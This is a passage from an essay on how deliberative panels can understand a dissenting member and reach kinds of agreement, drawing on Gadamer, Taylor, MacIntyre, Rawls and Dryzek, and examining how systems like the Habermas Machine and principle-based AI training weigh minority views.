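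The American philosopher Georgia Warnke proposed a way to reconcile these passages in her 1987 book on Gadamer. On her reading, partners reach agreement in his sense when each one's view takes account of the other's, even if they still disagree. This reading is charitable, since Gadamer writes of being "at one". But the alternative is that people must adopt a view to understand it, which would mean that an atheist could not understand a sermon.

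Habermas and Gadamer both think people who seriously discuss a claim want to know whether it is right, but they differ over how to judge a discussion that ends in disagreement. Under Habermas's discourse principle, a norm remains unjustified until participants can show that everyone concerned could accept it. Gadamer could still call the conversation a success if it changed how the partners saw the matter. He also thinks nobody can know in advance what will come out of a genuine conversation, which makes it hard for an organiser to promise a developer any particular result.

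### Taylor's language for two cultures

In *Understanding and Ethnocentricity* (1985), Taylor argues that scholars who study a society very different from their own need "a language of perspicuous contrast", in which they can describe both ways of life as different responses to something that people in both societies have to deal with. He rejects the two choices these scholars seem to have, which are to explain and judge the society's practices in their own vocabulary or to repeat its members' own account. Scholars who only repeat that account can never say that the members are mistaken about anything.

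Taylor's main example is magic. One school of anthropologists read magical rites as primitive technology that did not work. A more sympathetic school read them as symbols through which people expressed what mattered to them. Taylor thinks both schools applied a distinction from their own culture, between controlling the world and finding meaning in it, to people who had never drawn it. Anthropologists could describe the rites properly only after noticing that the distinction was peculiar to modern Western life. Such a contrast between cultures could show that the people studied have misunderstood something, that the scholar has, or that both have.

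On the care-home panel, "preference" is the majority's term and "duty" is the dissenting member's. To describe both views, the panel could start from the fact that in every society some people become unable to look after themselves, and somebody has to care for them. The dissenting member thinks this task falls to the son because the woman who needs care is his mother. The majority thinks it falls to whoever has agreed to take it on, whether that is her son or a paid nurse. The majority can object that the dissenting member's arrangement gives people burdens they never accepted. The dissenting member can object that the majority's arrangement leaves old people dependent on someone else's willingness to care for them.

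This description presents the majority's view as one answer among others, no longer as the neutral background to hers. She might still object that the word "task" makes care sound like work anyone could do equally well. The panel would then have to look for a better word, since its description has to satisfy both sides.

Taylor developed the point in *Understanding the Other* (2002), an essay on Gadamer that contrasts knowing an object with coming to an understanding with a person. People can reject what is said about them, unlike the rocks a geologist studies. An understanding also depends on who the parties are. A history of Rome's decline written in eighteenth-century England will differ from one written in Brazil centuries from now, because the two authors compare Rome with different things, and both may be accurate. Finally, the parties may have to change what they wanted from the exchange.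 The four came to settle a rule for an assistant and may discover that they first need to settle what the rule is about. Taylor admits that understanding others can be painful, because a person who accepts that they live in a different but fully human way can no longer think of her own way as simply normal.

The four need a way to tell whether they have understood the dissenting member. In a 1971 essay, Taylor says that a successful interpretation makes clear what was confused before, and he recognizes the weakness of this standard: "What if someone does not 'see' the adequacy" of an interpretation? An interpreter can offer further readings that support the first, but Taylor concludes that some people will have to change themselves before they can see that it is adequate. A panel has an advantage over readers of ancient texts, because the dissenting member is in the room and can say whether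 the four have understood her. She may misdescribe her own beliefs, but her answer is still much better evidence than the majority's satisfaction with its own summary.

### MacIntyre on learning a rival tradition

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre was less confident that people can build a language to describe two traditions fairly. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he argued that people inherit their standards of good reasoning from a tradition and have no neutral standards outside all traditions. He thought that anyone who wants to understand a rival tradition must learn it as a "second first language". She must learn by taking part, as a child does or an anthropologist who lives with people for years, rather than by translating foreign words into her own.

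One of MacIntyre's examples is a city in Northern Ireland. Its Irish name, Doire Columcille, refers to St Columba's oak grove and implies a community that has existed since the sixth century. Its English name, Londonderry, refers to a seventeenth-century settlement. A dictionary can pair the two names, but a reader who relies on it will miss what people claim when they choose one. Only someone fluent in both languages can tell what does not translate. MacIntyre was especially suspicious of modern international languages, whose speakers assume they can translate anything into them. A panel that talks about users, options and preferences probably makes this assumption.

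MacIntyre still thought that traditions could be criticized. A tradition can fail by its own standards when it meets problems that it cannot solve. Someone who understands a rival tradition from the inside may then see that the rival can solve those problems and explain why the first tradition could not. For MacIntyre, understanding therefore prepares people to judge which tradition is better.

The judgment could go against the dissenting member. Her tradition may have developed where parents had several children living nearby and seldom lived long once they were frail. It may offer little guidance to an only child whose mother could live with dementia for fifteen years. But the majority could also have trouble defending its view if people who regard every obligation as chosen cannot explain who should look after someone nobody chooses to care for.

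No panel has years for this. Taylor's approach is more practical because people can try to describe the contrast in an afternoon. But MacIntyre gives a reason to distrust the result if nobody present has lived with both views. Organisers could reduce the problem by inviting people who have, such as immigrants' children who nursed a parent at home while their neighbours' parents moved into care homes.

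### What the majority must learn about the duty

To state a duty correctly, the four need to know who owes it, to whom, what ends it and who can waive it. They can find out by asking the dissenting member about cases. Does a son still owe his mother care if his sister already lives with her? If the mother says she would prefer a home, is he released, or should he suspect that she is trying to spare him? Does he owe her care if she used to beat him? If he pays for an excellent home, has he done his duty or paid to avoid it?

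Suppose she answers that brothers and sisters share the duty and that a violent parent forfeits it. The mother may release her son, but he should not press her to. His money can help him fulfil the duty but cannot replace his presence. The four could then write:

She believes that a son owes his mother his own presence and care because she raised him. He can share this duty with others, but he cannot pay someone to take it over, and only his mother can release him from it. An assistant that begins by asking what would suit him starts with the wrong question.

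They can check the statement on a case nobody has mentioned, such as a widowed daughter-in-law. If they correctly predict what the dissenting member will say about her, they have learned more than the statement's wording.

These details also affect the argument from discourse ethics. When the panel tested a duty of care by Habermas's universalization principle, one objection concerned children whose parents had beaten them. If the dissenting member's duty never applied to such parents, the panel rejected a norm she had not proposed. Her actual norm might still fail for other reasons, such as its effect on people who would have to give up their work. But participants cannot test a norm until they know what it is, so even a panel that aims at agreement must first understand what its members are proposing.

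The dissenting member must also learn to state the majority's view, and may find that its members don't all share one. One of the four distrusts companies that give moral advice, and another is thinking of her aunt. The third may believe that the son does have a duty, but that software shouldn't be what reminds him of it. A summary that contrasts "the majority" with "the minority" misses the third member's view almost as badly as the first draft missed the dissenter's.

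### Warnke on disputes over shared principles

Warnke applied hermeneutics to politics in *Justice and Interpretation* (1992) and *Legitimate Differences* (1999). She thinks many disputes that look like conflicts between principles are disagreements about what the same principles mean. Both sides of the American abortion debate, for example, value life and liberty but interpret them differently. She compares citizens to readers of literature. People who disagree about *Hamlet* can learn from each other's readings and don't usually conclude that only one reading can be legitimate.

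Warnke rejects some interpretations. A reading of *Hamlet* fails if it ignores half the play, and a political interpretation can fail to make sense of the principle it claims to explain. She also rejects interpretations that deny other people a place in the discussion. She agrees with Habermas on this for a hermeneutic reason, which is that when people cannot take part, everyone else loses the chance to learn from their interpretations.

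Her approach suits written principles for AI because the members of a panel have a text in front of them. The dissenting member's quarrel with Claude's constitution, for instance, is about whether a son's "purview" includes his mother's care. On this approach, the dissenting member is offering a reading of the principle, so the four can no longer dismiss her as someone who does not value freedom. They also have to defend their own reading, which they may have taken until now for the plain meaning of the text.

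The comparison is limited because Warnke writes about citizens whose principles come from their own history and institutions. People a company recruits from around the world have no such connection to its document, and some may want to reject a principle outright. If the organisers ask only how to interpret the text, these participants cannot say so.

### Habermas on power, and Gadamer's reply

The best-known criticism of Gadamer came from Habermas, in a debate that began in 1967. According to *The Habermas-Gadamer Debate*, critical theorists before Habermas had generally viewed hermeneutics negatively, whereas he accepted that scholars cannot study a society without entering into its language. But he thought Gadamer trusted tradition too much. An inherited agreement may look free but result from power, even if the people who share it are sincere.

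Suppose that in the dissenting member's home town daughters did nearly all the nursing, and that a daughter who refused could expect to lose her inheritance. After a few generations everyone there, including the daughters, speaks of love and duty. An interpreter who learns to use these words as the townspeople do could describe the duty accurately without learning about the inheritance. Habermas compared this kind of case to psychoanalysis. A patient may sincerely misreport his own motives, and the analyst needs a theory of how such distortions arise to recognise them. Habermas wanted a similar theory for societies. He also wanted a standard for judging whether communication is distorted, and he looked for it in what people would agree to if nobody could pressure them. He later developed this idea into his rules of argument.

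Gadamer answered that the critic stands in a tradition too. Suspicion of inherited authority is itself inherited from the Enlightenment, which in his view had a "prejudice against prejudice itself". In an afterword to *Truth and Method*, he agreed with Habermas that people need to reflect critically on the understanding they start from, but he considered perfect enlightenment an illusion. He also denied that he was defending obedience. He wrote that true authority need not be authoritarian, and he condemned the slogan "The party is always right" because it protects leaders from criticism that might be true.

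Gadamer also objected to the comparison with psychoanalysis. A patient goes to an analyst for help, but nobody has asked a social critic to treat his fellow citizens. *Truth and Method* already describes such a person, who claims to understand others better than they understand themselves and so keeps their claims at a distance. Gadamer saw this attitude in charity and welfare work, where he thought it served to dominate people. The four would adopt this attitude if they decided that the dissenting member believes in the duty only because her home town pressured her to.

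Gadamer is right that every critic starts with prejudgments, but this doesn't show how to distinguish a prejudgment that helps people understand from one that serves somebody's power. His answer was that local prejudices die away with time. He originally wrote that only distance in time could solve the problem, but later softened this to "often" and explained in a note that other kinds of distance can help too.

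A panel cannot wait for hindsight, but it can gain some distance by collecting evidence from outside the conversation. It could ask who did the nursing in such towns, what happened to those who refused, and what they say when their relatives are not listening. Nobody needs to stand above all traditions to ask these questions. The dissenting member may want the answers more than anyone, because they could show her which parts of the duty she still wants to defend. The panel should examine the majority's view in the same way, for instance by asking which businesses profit when an assistant presents residential care as a normal choice. The members would not learn these things by interpreting each other's words, however carefully, so Habermas's objection succeeds to that extent.

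### The need to decide and the burden of explaining

Critics also object that reaching an understanding does not produce a decision, so the developer may be left without a recommendation. Gadamer partly answers this objection. He held that a judge works out what a law means by deciding the case, rather than first grasping its meaning and then applying it. In the same way, the panel would work out what it means by a user's "purview" by considering what the assistant should say to this son.

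But a judge has the authority to decide, and Gadamer doesn't explain which of five interpreters should have it. Warnke's comparison with literature doesn't settle this either, because a theatre can stage *Hamlet* differently every season, while the assistant has to give the son an answer today. A panel that must recommend something therefore needs a decision rule from outside hermeneutics, such as a vote. Understanding can change the proposal they vote on. The four might accept parts of the duty as the dissenting member has now explained it, and if they reject all of it, they will at least be rejecting a view she holds.

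A more serious practical problem is that if the panel aims at understanding, most of the explaining will fall to the dissenting member. She lives among people who think as the majority does, so she already knows a good deal about their outlook, while they know little about hers. She may have to describe her father's last years to four strangers who can then outvote her. In the larger panel, 20 people can share the explaining, but the others may treat each of them as a spokesperson for a whole culture.

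The political theorist Ruth Abbey makes a related criticism of Taylor in *Comparativists and cosmopolitans on cross cultural conversations*. She argues that although he emphasises conversation, he depicts the people whom scholars interpret as "hermeneutic patients rather than hermeneutic agents". The essay she criticises is about historians and anthropologists, who often study people unable to answer them. Panel members can answer each other, but a panel would still put its minority in the same position if the majority asked all the questions and wrote all the summaries.

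Gadamer touches on this inequality without explaining it. He observes that when two people each speak their own language and understand the other's, one of the languages always tends to take over, "as if impelled by a higher force". On a panel, that force is more likely to be the size of the majority. He also says that every serious translation is "clearer and flatter than the original", so even a fair summary will probably lose some of what the dissenting member meant.

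In principle, hermeneutics places the burden of understanding on both sides. Taylor insists that an understanding has two parties, and Gadamer describes openness as accepting some things that count against oneself, even though no one else forces one to. But a majority that has enough votes to get its way can decline to make the effort, and neither philosopher offers a way to prevent this.

Organisers can ask the four to write the first account of the dissenting member's view, so that she only has to correct it, and to explain their own view equally carefully, including why they think the decision belongs to the son, which people rarely ask them to justify. With written testimony or paid witnesses, she would not be the panel's only source on filial duty. She should also be free to stop explaining, and the report can then record that the others did not fully understand her reasons.

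If the panel aimed at agreement under Habermas's principle, she would still have to explain how the norm affects her and then persuade everyone else to accept it. When the aim is understanding, she can stop once the others understand her view, whether or not they share it.

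## Agreements that leave the disagreement standing

Once the members of the care-home panel understand each other, they must still give the developer a recommendation, and they may be no closer to sharing reasons than when they began. Political theorists have described several kinds of agreement that are still possible. People may accept the same principle or the same decision for different reasons, or agree only on what exactly divides them.

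### Shared principles, separate reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that citizens of a free society will always hold different comprehensive doctrines, his term for religious, moral and political outlooks. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he proposed that they could still reach an overlapping consensus, in which each group endorses the principles behind society's basic institutions for reasons drawn from its own doctrine.

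*Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) quotes an example from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Some Christians support religious toleration because each person answers to God for their own beliefs. Secular followers of John Locke support it because force cannot change what people believe. Kantians support it because they care about autonomy, and followers of John Stuart Mill because they want ideas to compete freely. They can all accept toleration without giving up a premise.

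Rawls required that everyone's reasons for accepting an agreement be moral. He rejected a modus vivendi, a truce people accept as the best they can get for now, because it is likely to collapse when the balance of power shifts. Minorities have the most to gain from this requirement. If 80 members of the larger panel respect the other 20 only because they need their votes, that respect will end once the 80 can win without them.

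In return, members of a minority must find support for the shared principles in their own outlook. Dryzek and Niemeyer object that Rawls counts people as reasonable only if they are committed to basic liberal principles, which makes their agreement on a liberal conception of justice unsurprising. All the supporters of toleration in Waldron's example are liberals of some kind. The dissenting member could easily accept "The assistant must not help a son deceive his mother", but she would have more trouble with "The assistant must treat adults as free to choose their obligations", which the majority may consider just as basic. If the majority makes that principle a test of being reasonable, it rules out her objection before the discussion starts.

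In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, Charles Taylor (1996) applies Rawls's model to agreement between cultures. He cites the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who was certain that only his own justification of human rights had a firm foundation in truth. Maritain could still agree on the rights themselves with people who were equally certain of a different justification.

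Taylor doubts that everyone could state such an agreement in the language of rights. "It is wrong to kill me" and "I have a right to life" are not equivalent, because a right belongs to a person, who can in principle waive it and has a part in enforcing it. He therefore separates the Western legal forms from the philosophy that came with them, which gives great importance to the individual and consent. Other societies might adopt one without the other, though he suspects they would need to modify both.

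The distinction affects how a panel should record a duty. The dissenting member thinks a mother can release her son from the duty, so "The mother has a right to her son's care" comes fairly close to that member's view. The same sentence would misrepresent someone who believes that God imposed the duty and that no mother can waive it, even though both people want the son to look after his mother.

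Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996) summarises a paper Taylor presented at a workshop in Bangkok. He pointed out that Buddhist reverence for life and the Western humanist tradition both support human life and dignity, from very different starting points. He expected people to agree on norms while still finding each other's ideals unfamiliar. A panel that followed him could therefore agree on a norm first, without waiting for a fusion of horizons, and try to understand each other's reasons afterwards. This order spares minority members from having to explain their whole outlook before they gain anything.

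This kind of consensus may be harder on people in a minority within their own tradition. Taylor advised campaigners for rights such as gender equality not to present them as a radical break with the past, because this could provoke a fundamentalist backlash. The advice is prudent, but it requires women who are waiting for equality to be patient. Another participant, Donald Emmerson, added that people in authoritarian states would have little opportunity to reach such a consensus.

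Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, brought overlapping consensus into the debate about AI with *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, and that they do not need to identify the true moral theory. He considered human rights a possible basis for such agreement. He also discussed combining people's views by voting, and choosing principles behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own position in society.

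Gabriel's proposal has the advantage that a developer doesn't have to declare anyone's religion or philosophy mistaken. But it is open to Taylor's doubts about the language of rights, and to the objection that Rawls relied on a shared liberal tradition, which people recruited from around the world may not have. Human rights also don't settle most of what an assistant should do. An assistant could list the son's options, describe the dispute about filial duty, or urge him to keep his mother at home without violating anyone's rights.

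### Shared decisions without a shared theory

In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a less ambitious kind of agreement, the "incompletely theorized agreement", where people accept a decision and leave open which theory justifies it. Alasdair MacIntyre had noticed something similar among ethicists, who often agreed about practical cases while disagreeing about the foundations of morality. Dryzek and Niemeyer reply that these were mainly Western ethicists, whose differences were small compared with some found elsewhere in the world.

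The panel could agree in this way that the assistant should tell the son how to get his mother's needs assessed. The dissenting member keeps her whole view, and nobody has to summarize it and risk getting it wrong. But the report leaves her view out, and the developer learns little about what the assistant should do in the next case.

Unequal power can also produce such an agreement. Dryzek and Niemeyer describe environmentalists who accept "responsible development" in mediation, though it is still not their first choice, because they fear the alternative is irresponsible development. On the care-home panel, the dissenting member may sign a text because she expects to lose a vote four to one. Mediation practitioners claim that their agreements last, but they credit this to hard work by everyone involved, including an effort to recognise the other side's values as legitimate.

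Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), were more concerned with the reasons people give in public. They asked citizens to economize on disagreement, which means justifying a position in the way that rejects as little as possible of the opposing one. The majority could defend a neutral list of options by saying that no son owes his mother care, or by saying that a software company should not rule on family duties. The second argument does not reject the dissenting member's claim about the son. In return, she can argue that the assistant neglects the mother, without accusing people who use care homes of abandoning their parents.

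Members of a minority lose less this way when they are outvoted, because the majority has not officially declared their view false. But people may choose the gentler argument when it isn't their real one. If the four believe that the duty does not exist but mention only the company's role, the dissenting member will misunderstand why she lost.

Gutmann and Thompson also expect reciprocity, which Dryzek and Niemeyer explain as giving reasons that opponents can accept and connecting those reasons to general moral principles. Iris Marion Young objects to norms that favour general, well-ordered speech, and her objection applies here too, since a reason like "She raised him" may sound too particular to qualify.

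### Agreement about the disagreement

Dryzek and Niemeyer hope to combine pluralism with consensus by moving the agreement to another level. They start from the idea that people's preferences depend on their values and on their beliefs about what would happen. People can agree on any of these directly. They can also reach a meta-consensus about each of them while they continue to disagree:

- In a normative meta-consensus, they recognise each other's values as legitimate without agreeing on which should have priority.
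- In an epistemic meta-consensus, they accept that the disputed factual beliefs are credible and relevant.
- In a preference meta-consensus, they agree on which options are acceptable or on how to arrange the choice between them.

A normative meta-consensus would mean that all five panel members accept both filial duty and free choice as legitimate concerns. They might disagree about whether frail parents usually decline after leaving home, yet accept that a sensible person could hold either view. They could then agree on a short list of possible instructions for the assistant and vote.

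Dryzek and Niemeyer's hardest case is a dialogue on HIV and AIDS policy in Colorado, in which 60 to 70 people advised the state government. They included gay activists, people with AIDS, and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against legal protection for gay people. One activist refused to continue until the group treated AIDS as a public health issue rather than a moral one, but the Christians saw it as entirely a moral issue. Everyone wanted to reduce suffering and death, but this did not end the deadlock.

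The activists and the Christians made progress after each side realised that it would not change the other's values. They agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit the range of moral perspectives in a community. Both sides then consented to moral education in schools, which the activists still objected to, and to sexually explicit material aimed at gay people, which the Christians still objected to. When a discussion of whether being gay was a lifestyle choice threatened to get out of hand, the mediator suggested that everyone go home.

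The case is good evidence that people can reach a meta-consensus across a deep moral division, but the gay participants had to treat as legitimate, at least for HIV policy, the values of people who still wanted the state to deny them protection. Dryzek and Niemeyer acknowledge that such recognition can come too early. Campaigners against racial discrimination, for example, might have weakened their case by accepting racist values as legitimate. The dissenting member may feel that she would weaken her own case by recognizing a value that, in her view, gives sons an excuse to neglect their mothers.

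Politicians can also manufacture a meta-consensus. Before a poll in which Australians deliberated about becoming a republic, participants' preferences already lined up fairly well along a single dimension. Dryzek and Niemeyer suspect this was because campaigners had successfully portrayed the proposal as a "politician's republic". People were arguing about elitism, and the choice between republic and monarchy became the main dimension only after deliberation.

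Agreement about the options can decide which one wins. Suppose the panel considers three instructions for the assistant: say nothing about duty, mention that some people feel an obligation, or tell the son that he has one. The organisers arrange these on a line from least to most emphasis on duty. A member's ranking is single-peaked if she likes options less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. When an odd number of people all have single-peaked rankings, one option beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, so a chairperson can't change the result by changing the order of voting.

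Two of the majority want the assistant to say nothing. The other two want it to mention the feeling, with silence as their second choice. The dissenting member wants it to state the duty. The organisers assume that mentioning the feeling is her second choice, since it is the closest option to her first. If so, mentioning the feeling would beat silence by three to two and stating the duty by four to one, and everyone could call it a compromise.

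But she may prefer silence to a mention that describes a duty as a feeling. With that ranking, silence beats the mention by three to two. Her ranking isn't single-peaked, because she puts the middle option last. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite the political theorist Christian List's view that someone with such a ranking must be judging the options on a different dimension. She is judging how accurately the assistant describes the duty, while the organisers are measuring how much emphasis it gets. If they assumed that everyone ranks the options by emphasis, they would count her as accepting a compromise she rejects.

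### Whether reasons and preferences match

A group can reach meta-consensus and still make a careless decision. *The Ends of Deliberation* (Niemeyer and Dryzek, 2007) therefore proposes intersubjective consistency as a further test. Any two people in the group should agree on what to do about as much as they agree on values and beliefs.

They tested this with a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through protected rainforest in north-eastern Australia. Twelve jurors met for four days. Before and after the jury, they sorted 42 statements about the road from "most agree" to "most disagree" and ranked five policies, from sealing the road to closing it. For each of the 66 pairs of jurors, Niemeyer and Dryzek calculated how similar the two sortings were and how similar the two rankings were. Before the jury met, these two measures were almost unrelated across the pairs, with a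 correlation of −0.12. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.75.

The jurors had lost confidence in two claims that the opposing campaigns had promoted: that erosion from the road was permanently damaging coral reefs, and that the road gave people important access to remote areas. They worried more about the development the road would bring. Before deliberation, no policy was the first choice of more than four jurors, but by the end seven wanted to close the road.

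The change also broke up an incompletely theorized agreement. Jurors with one outlook favoured keeping the road because it already existed, while those with another favoured it because they hoped an upgrade would reduce the damage. When concern about the reef faded, the second outlook and its part in the agreement faded too. Niemeyer and Dryzek therefore exclude incompletely theorized agreements from their ideal, though they accept that these are common in practice. Their evidence comes from 12 people, each of whom appears in 11 pairs, and they present it as an illustration of the method.

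A larger study, *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023), has since used a revised measure, the Deliberative Reason Index. It covered 19 forums and had usable surveys from 387 of the 722 participants. The index rose in 16 of the forums. On a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1, the estimated effect of taking part in deliberation was 0.113. The Bloomfield jury, an extreme case, rose from −0.07 to 0.49. In a Swedish study, two groups that deliberated improved, while a control group that only answered the surveys did not.

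The index rose most where organisers first spent time helping participants work as a group, for example by letting them write their own rules for discussion. But *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, a follow-up with 22 cases, points out that group building and voting procedures overlapped heavily in the earlier data, so their effects are hard to separate. The 19 forums provide fairly good evidence that deliberation helps people connect their reasons to their preferences, but much weaker evidence about discussions between distant traditions, because all of them were in Western countries.

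Niemeyer and colleagues also take a high score to mean that participants understand how their own and other people's preferences relate to the reasons behind them. The surveys record what each person thinks and do not test this understanding directly, so a group could score well even if nobody could state an opponent's view in terms the opponent would accept.

The index may also treat a principled minority unfairly. It compares each pair's agreement on reasons with its agreement on preferences. Suppose the dissenting member and one of the majority agree about the mother's safety, the quality of care homes and nearly everything else, so that their answers on reasons correlate at 0.8. Their preferences about the instruction to the assistant correlate at −0.5, because for her the duty settles the matter. This pair is 0.92 away from the line of perfect consistency. Two people who disagree on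 both reasons and preferences, with a correlation of −0.5 on each, lie exactly on the line.

The dissenting member's individual score depends on her pairs with the other four, so she would appear to reason worse than they do. She may simply have treated one consideration as decisive, when it is just one of many statements in the correlation. Organisers can use the index to assess a forum, but should not use individual scores to decide whose reasoning is poor.

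### One text, different applications

Niemeyer and Dryzek's worry about agreements without shared reasons matters in practice when somebody has to apply the text. Waldron thinks that even his four supporters of toleration have accepted slightly different principles, and will back different actions exactly when they need the principle to resolve a dispute. If a government discovered how to change people's religious beliefs by subtle manipulation, for example, a Kantian would object as strongly as before, but someone who opposed coercion only because it doesn't work would have lost his reason to object.

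Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that the same problem affects any AI model trained on written principles. He draws on Gadamer's view that people work out what a rule requires by applying it to cases. He also cites research by Maarten Buyl and colleagues on training data in which an annotator, either a person or another model, chooses the better of two answers. Buyl and colleagues found that in a large portion of cases the principles conflicted or favoured neither answer. Annotators sometimes disagreed even when the principles all supported the same answer.

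Suppose the panel adopts two sentences: "The assistant should first ask what the mother wants" and "The assistant should respect the son's decision". If mother and son both want her to stay at home, the sentences support the same answer. If she wants to stay and he wants her to move, the sentences conflict. If he asks which of two equally good homes to visit first, neither sentence helps.

People who accept the same sentence for different reasons can still disagree about how to apply it. Suppose the son reports that his mother says she would be happy to move. The majority wanted him to have the relevant information, and he now has it, so in their view the assistant can help him look for a home. The dissenting member thinks a mother may say this to spare her son, so the assistant has not yet found out what the mother wants and should encourage the two of them to talk again.

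Annotators will settle this without another vote by the panel. If 80% of them read the sentence as the majority does, and a single annotator judges each case, about 20% of the training labels will follow the minority's reading. If the developer takes the majority verdict of three randomly chosen annotators, the share falls to about 10%, and with five, to about 6%. Nobody has decided to reject the minority's reading, and the developer can still truthfully say that everyone endorsed the principle. Razeghi warns that the labels alone do not show which judgments the annotators made or why.

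He doubts that a longer list of principles would close this gap, since somebody must still decide which principle takes precedence. He suggests recording why one principle prevailed over another, as a judge does in a written opinion. A panel could help by attaching its members' reasons to each sentence. An annotator who knew why the dissenting member had signed would at least recognise the mother's cheerful consent as a disputed case.

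The panel could also approve a set of sample answers, but a model writes new answers when people use it. Razeghi shows that the average penalty on the model's own answers differs from the average on the samples by at most 2 × *L* × *TV*. Here *L* is the largest possible penalty for a bad answer, and *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how different the two distributions of answers are. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Approval of the samples is therefore good evidence only if the model's own answers resemble them. The panel also needs to see the model's own answers, such as what it writes when a son tells it that his mother doesn't mind.

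Members can find many of these differences before they sign by testing each sentence on a few difficult cases. If they disagree about the mother's consent, they can add a rule for it or record both readings. If the disagreement first appears during training, the majority's reading will probably prevail, and the dissenting member's signature will still be on the text.

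## Systems that write one statement for a group, and how they weigh minorities

The panel could also leave the drafting to software. A mediation system collects people's opinions and returns a group statement, which the members can endorse or reject. The best-known one is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. The researchers also measured how far its statements lean towards each side, and concluded that it gives dissenting voices at least their due weight. The dissenting member of the care-home panel also needs the statement to say what she believes, which is different from leaning towards her side.

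### From private opinions to a group statement

Members first write down their opinions in private. In the experiments, each person in a group of about five had five minutes to write 10 to 200 words on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They did not talk to each other. The machine works like a mediator who visits each party in a separate room, and it is open to dispute whether people who never meet have deliberated at all.

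The machine's only information about the dissenting member is the paragraph she writes. If she writes only that family should come first, nothing in it shows that she means a duty from which only the mother can release her son. That became clear only through questions about sisters, violent parents and paid homes, and the machine in the experiments produced no questions. People who write well therefore start with an advantage.

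A language model then reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements. The researchers had trained it on earlier group statements that participants rated highly for quality. In their 2026 account of the machine, Tessler and colleagues say they included no special mechanism to make the candidates diverse or representative, and only prevented the model from suggesting exactly the same text twice. Ideally, they write, the candidates would reflect majority and minority opinions in proportion.

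The dissenting member depends heavily on this step because later steps can only choose among the drafts, whatever voting rule they use. If each draft independently has a one-in-five chance of presenting her duty as a duty, matching her share of the panel, the chance that at least one of the 16 does so is 97%. If each draft has only a one-in-twenty chance, because the model tends to turn duties into preferences, the figure falls to 56%.

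Next, a reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. This smaller language model, which the researchers trained on rankings by earlier participants, takes one member's opinion at a time and gives each draft a score *r*. The predicted chance that the member prefers draft A to draft B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean a 50% chance and a one-point lead for A means about 73%. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers people's preferences at this stage instead of asking for them. If a prediction is wrong, a draft that the dissenting member would have liked can be eliminated before she sees it.

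Tessler and colleagues regard this as a question of fairness, because people for whom the reward model is less accurate in effect have a confusing ballot paper. They expect more errors for people who write in non-standard English, who struggle to express their views, or who differ from the people in the training data. They suggest letting members see and correct the predictions about them, and having the system prompt people for more information when its predictions about them are uncertain. Both ideas would suit the dissenting member, but the system in the experiments included neither.

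The machine combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other draft wins. If none does because the contests form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method scores each chain of victories from one draft to another by its weakest victory. The winner is the draft whose best chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's best chain back. The researchers chose this method partly because nearly identical drafts do not split the vote.

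The machine repeats this procedure to produce several winners, which the real members then rank. The Schulze method picks one, and each member privately writes a critique of it. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning text to draft revised statements. The members rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The critique is the dissenting member's best opportunity to correct how the machine has represented her view. After reading the statement, she can write, "I said that he has a duty, not that family is one of his values," and a good reviser would restore her claim. But the revised drafts have to go through the same predictions and vote, and the experiments allowed no second critique. If the revision introduced a new mistake, she could rank it last or prefer the original statement, but she could not correct it.

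### Three statements and four ways of choosing

Suppose the machine has drafted three statements about the son and his mother, and the reward model predicts how each panel member would rate them, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Its predictions are the same for all four majority members.

| Statement | Each majority member | Dissenting member | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
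| "Help users choose freely" | 7 | 1 | **5.8** | 2401 | 1 |
| "Consider family responsibilities along with your own needs" | 6 | 4 | 5.6 | **5184** | 4 |
| "We disagree whether this is a duty; set out both views" | 5 | 6 | 5.2 | 3750 | **5** |

The mean favours free choice, and so does the Schulze method, since four of the five members prefer that statement to each of the others. The Schulze method would still choose it if the dissenting member rated free choice at 6 and the statement of disagreement at 7, because the method uses the order of her preferences but not their strength.

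Choosing by the product of the ratings selects the statement about family responsibilities, because a single very low rating pulls a product down sharply. The statement rewords the duty, so it is less of a compromise than it may appear. Under it, the son should weigh his responsibilities against his own needs, and the dissenting member denies that he is free to do this. She rated the statement 4, the neutral midpoint of the scale, so she doesn't agree with it.

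The minimum selects the statement of disagreement, which is a modest form of meta-consensus. It is the only one of the three statements that all five members at least somewhat agree with, so an organiser who wanted unanimous support would have to choose it. Neither the mean, the product nor the Schulze method selects it.

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, describe the predecessor of the Habermas Machine, which used ratings rather than rankings. They treat the mean, the product and the minimum as settings of one formula. For ratings *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the welfare of the group is

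W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)).

Here α sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. At α = 0 the formula gives the mean. At α = 1 it is undefined, so the *n*th root of the product replaces it, which ranks statements in the same order as the product. As α grows without limit, only the lowest rating counts.

With the panel's ratings, free choice wins when α is below about 0.3, the rewording about family responsibilities wins between about 0.3 and 5.4, and the statement of disagreement wins above that. An organiser who picked a moderate α to protect the minority would therefore get the rewording across a wide range of values. The formula compares how satisfied people are with a text, not whether the text describes them correctly.

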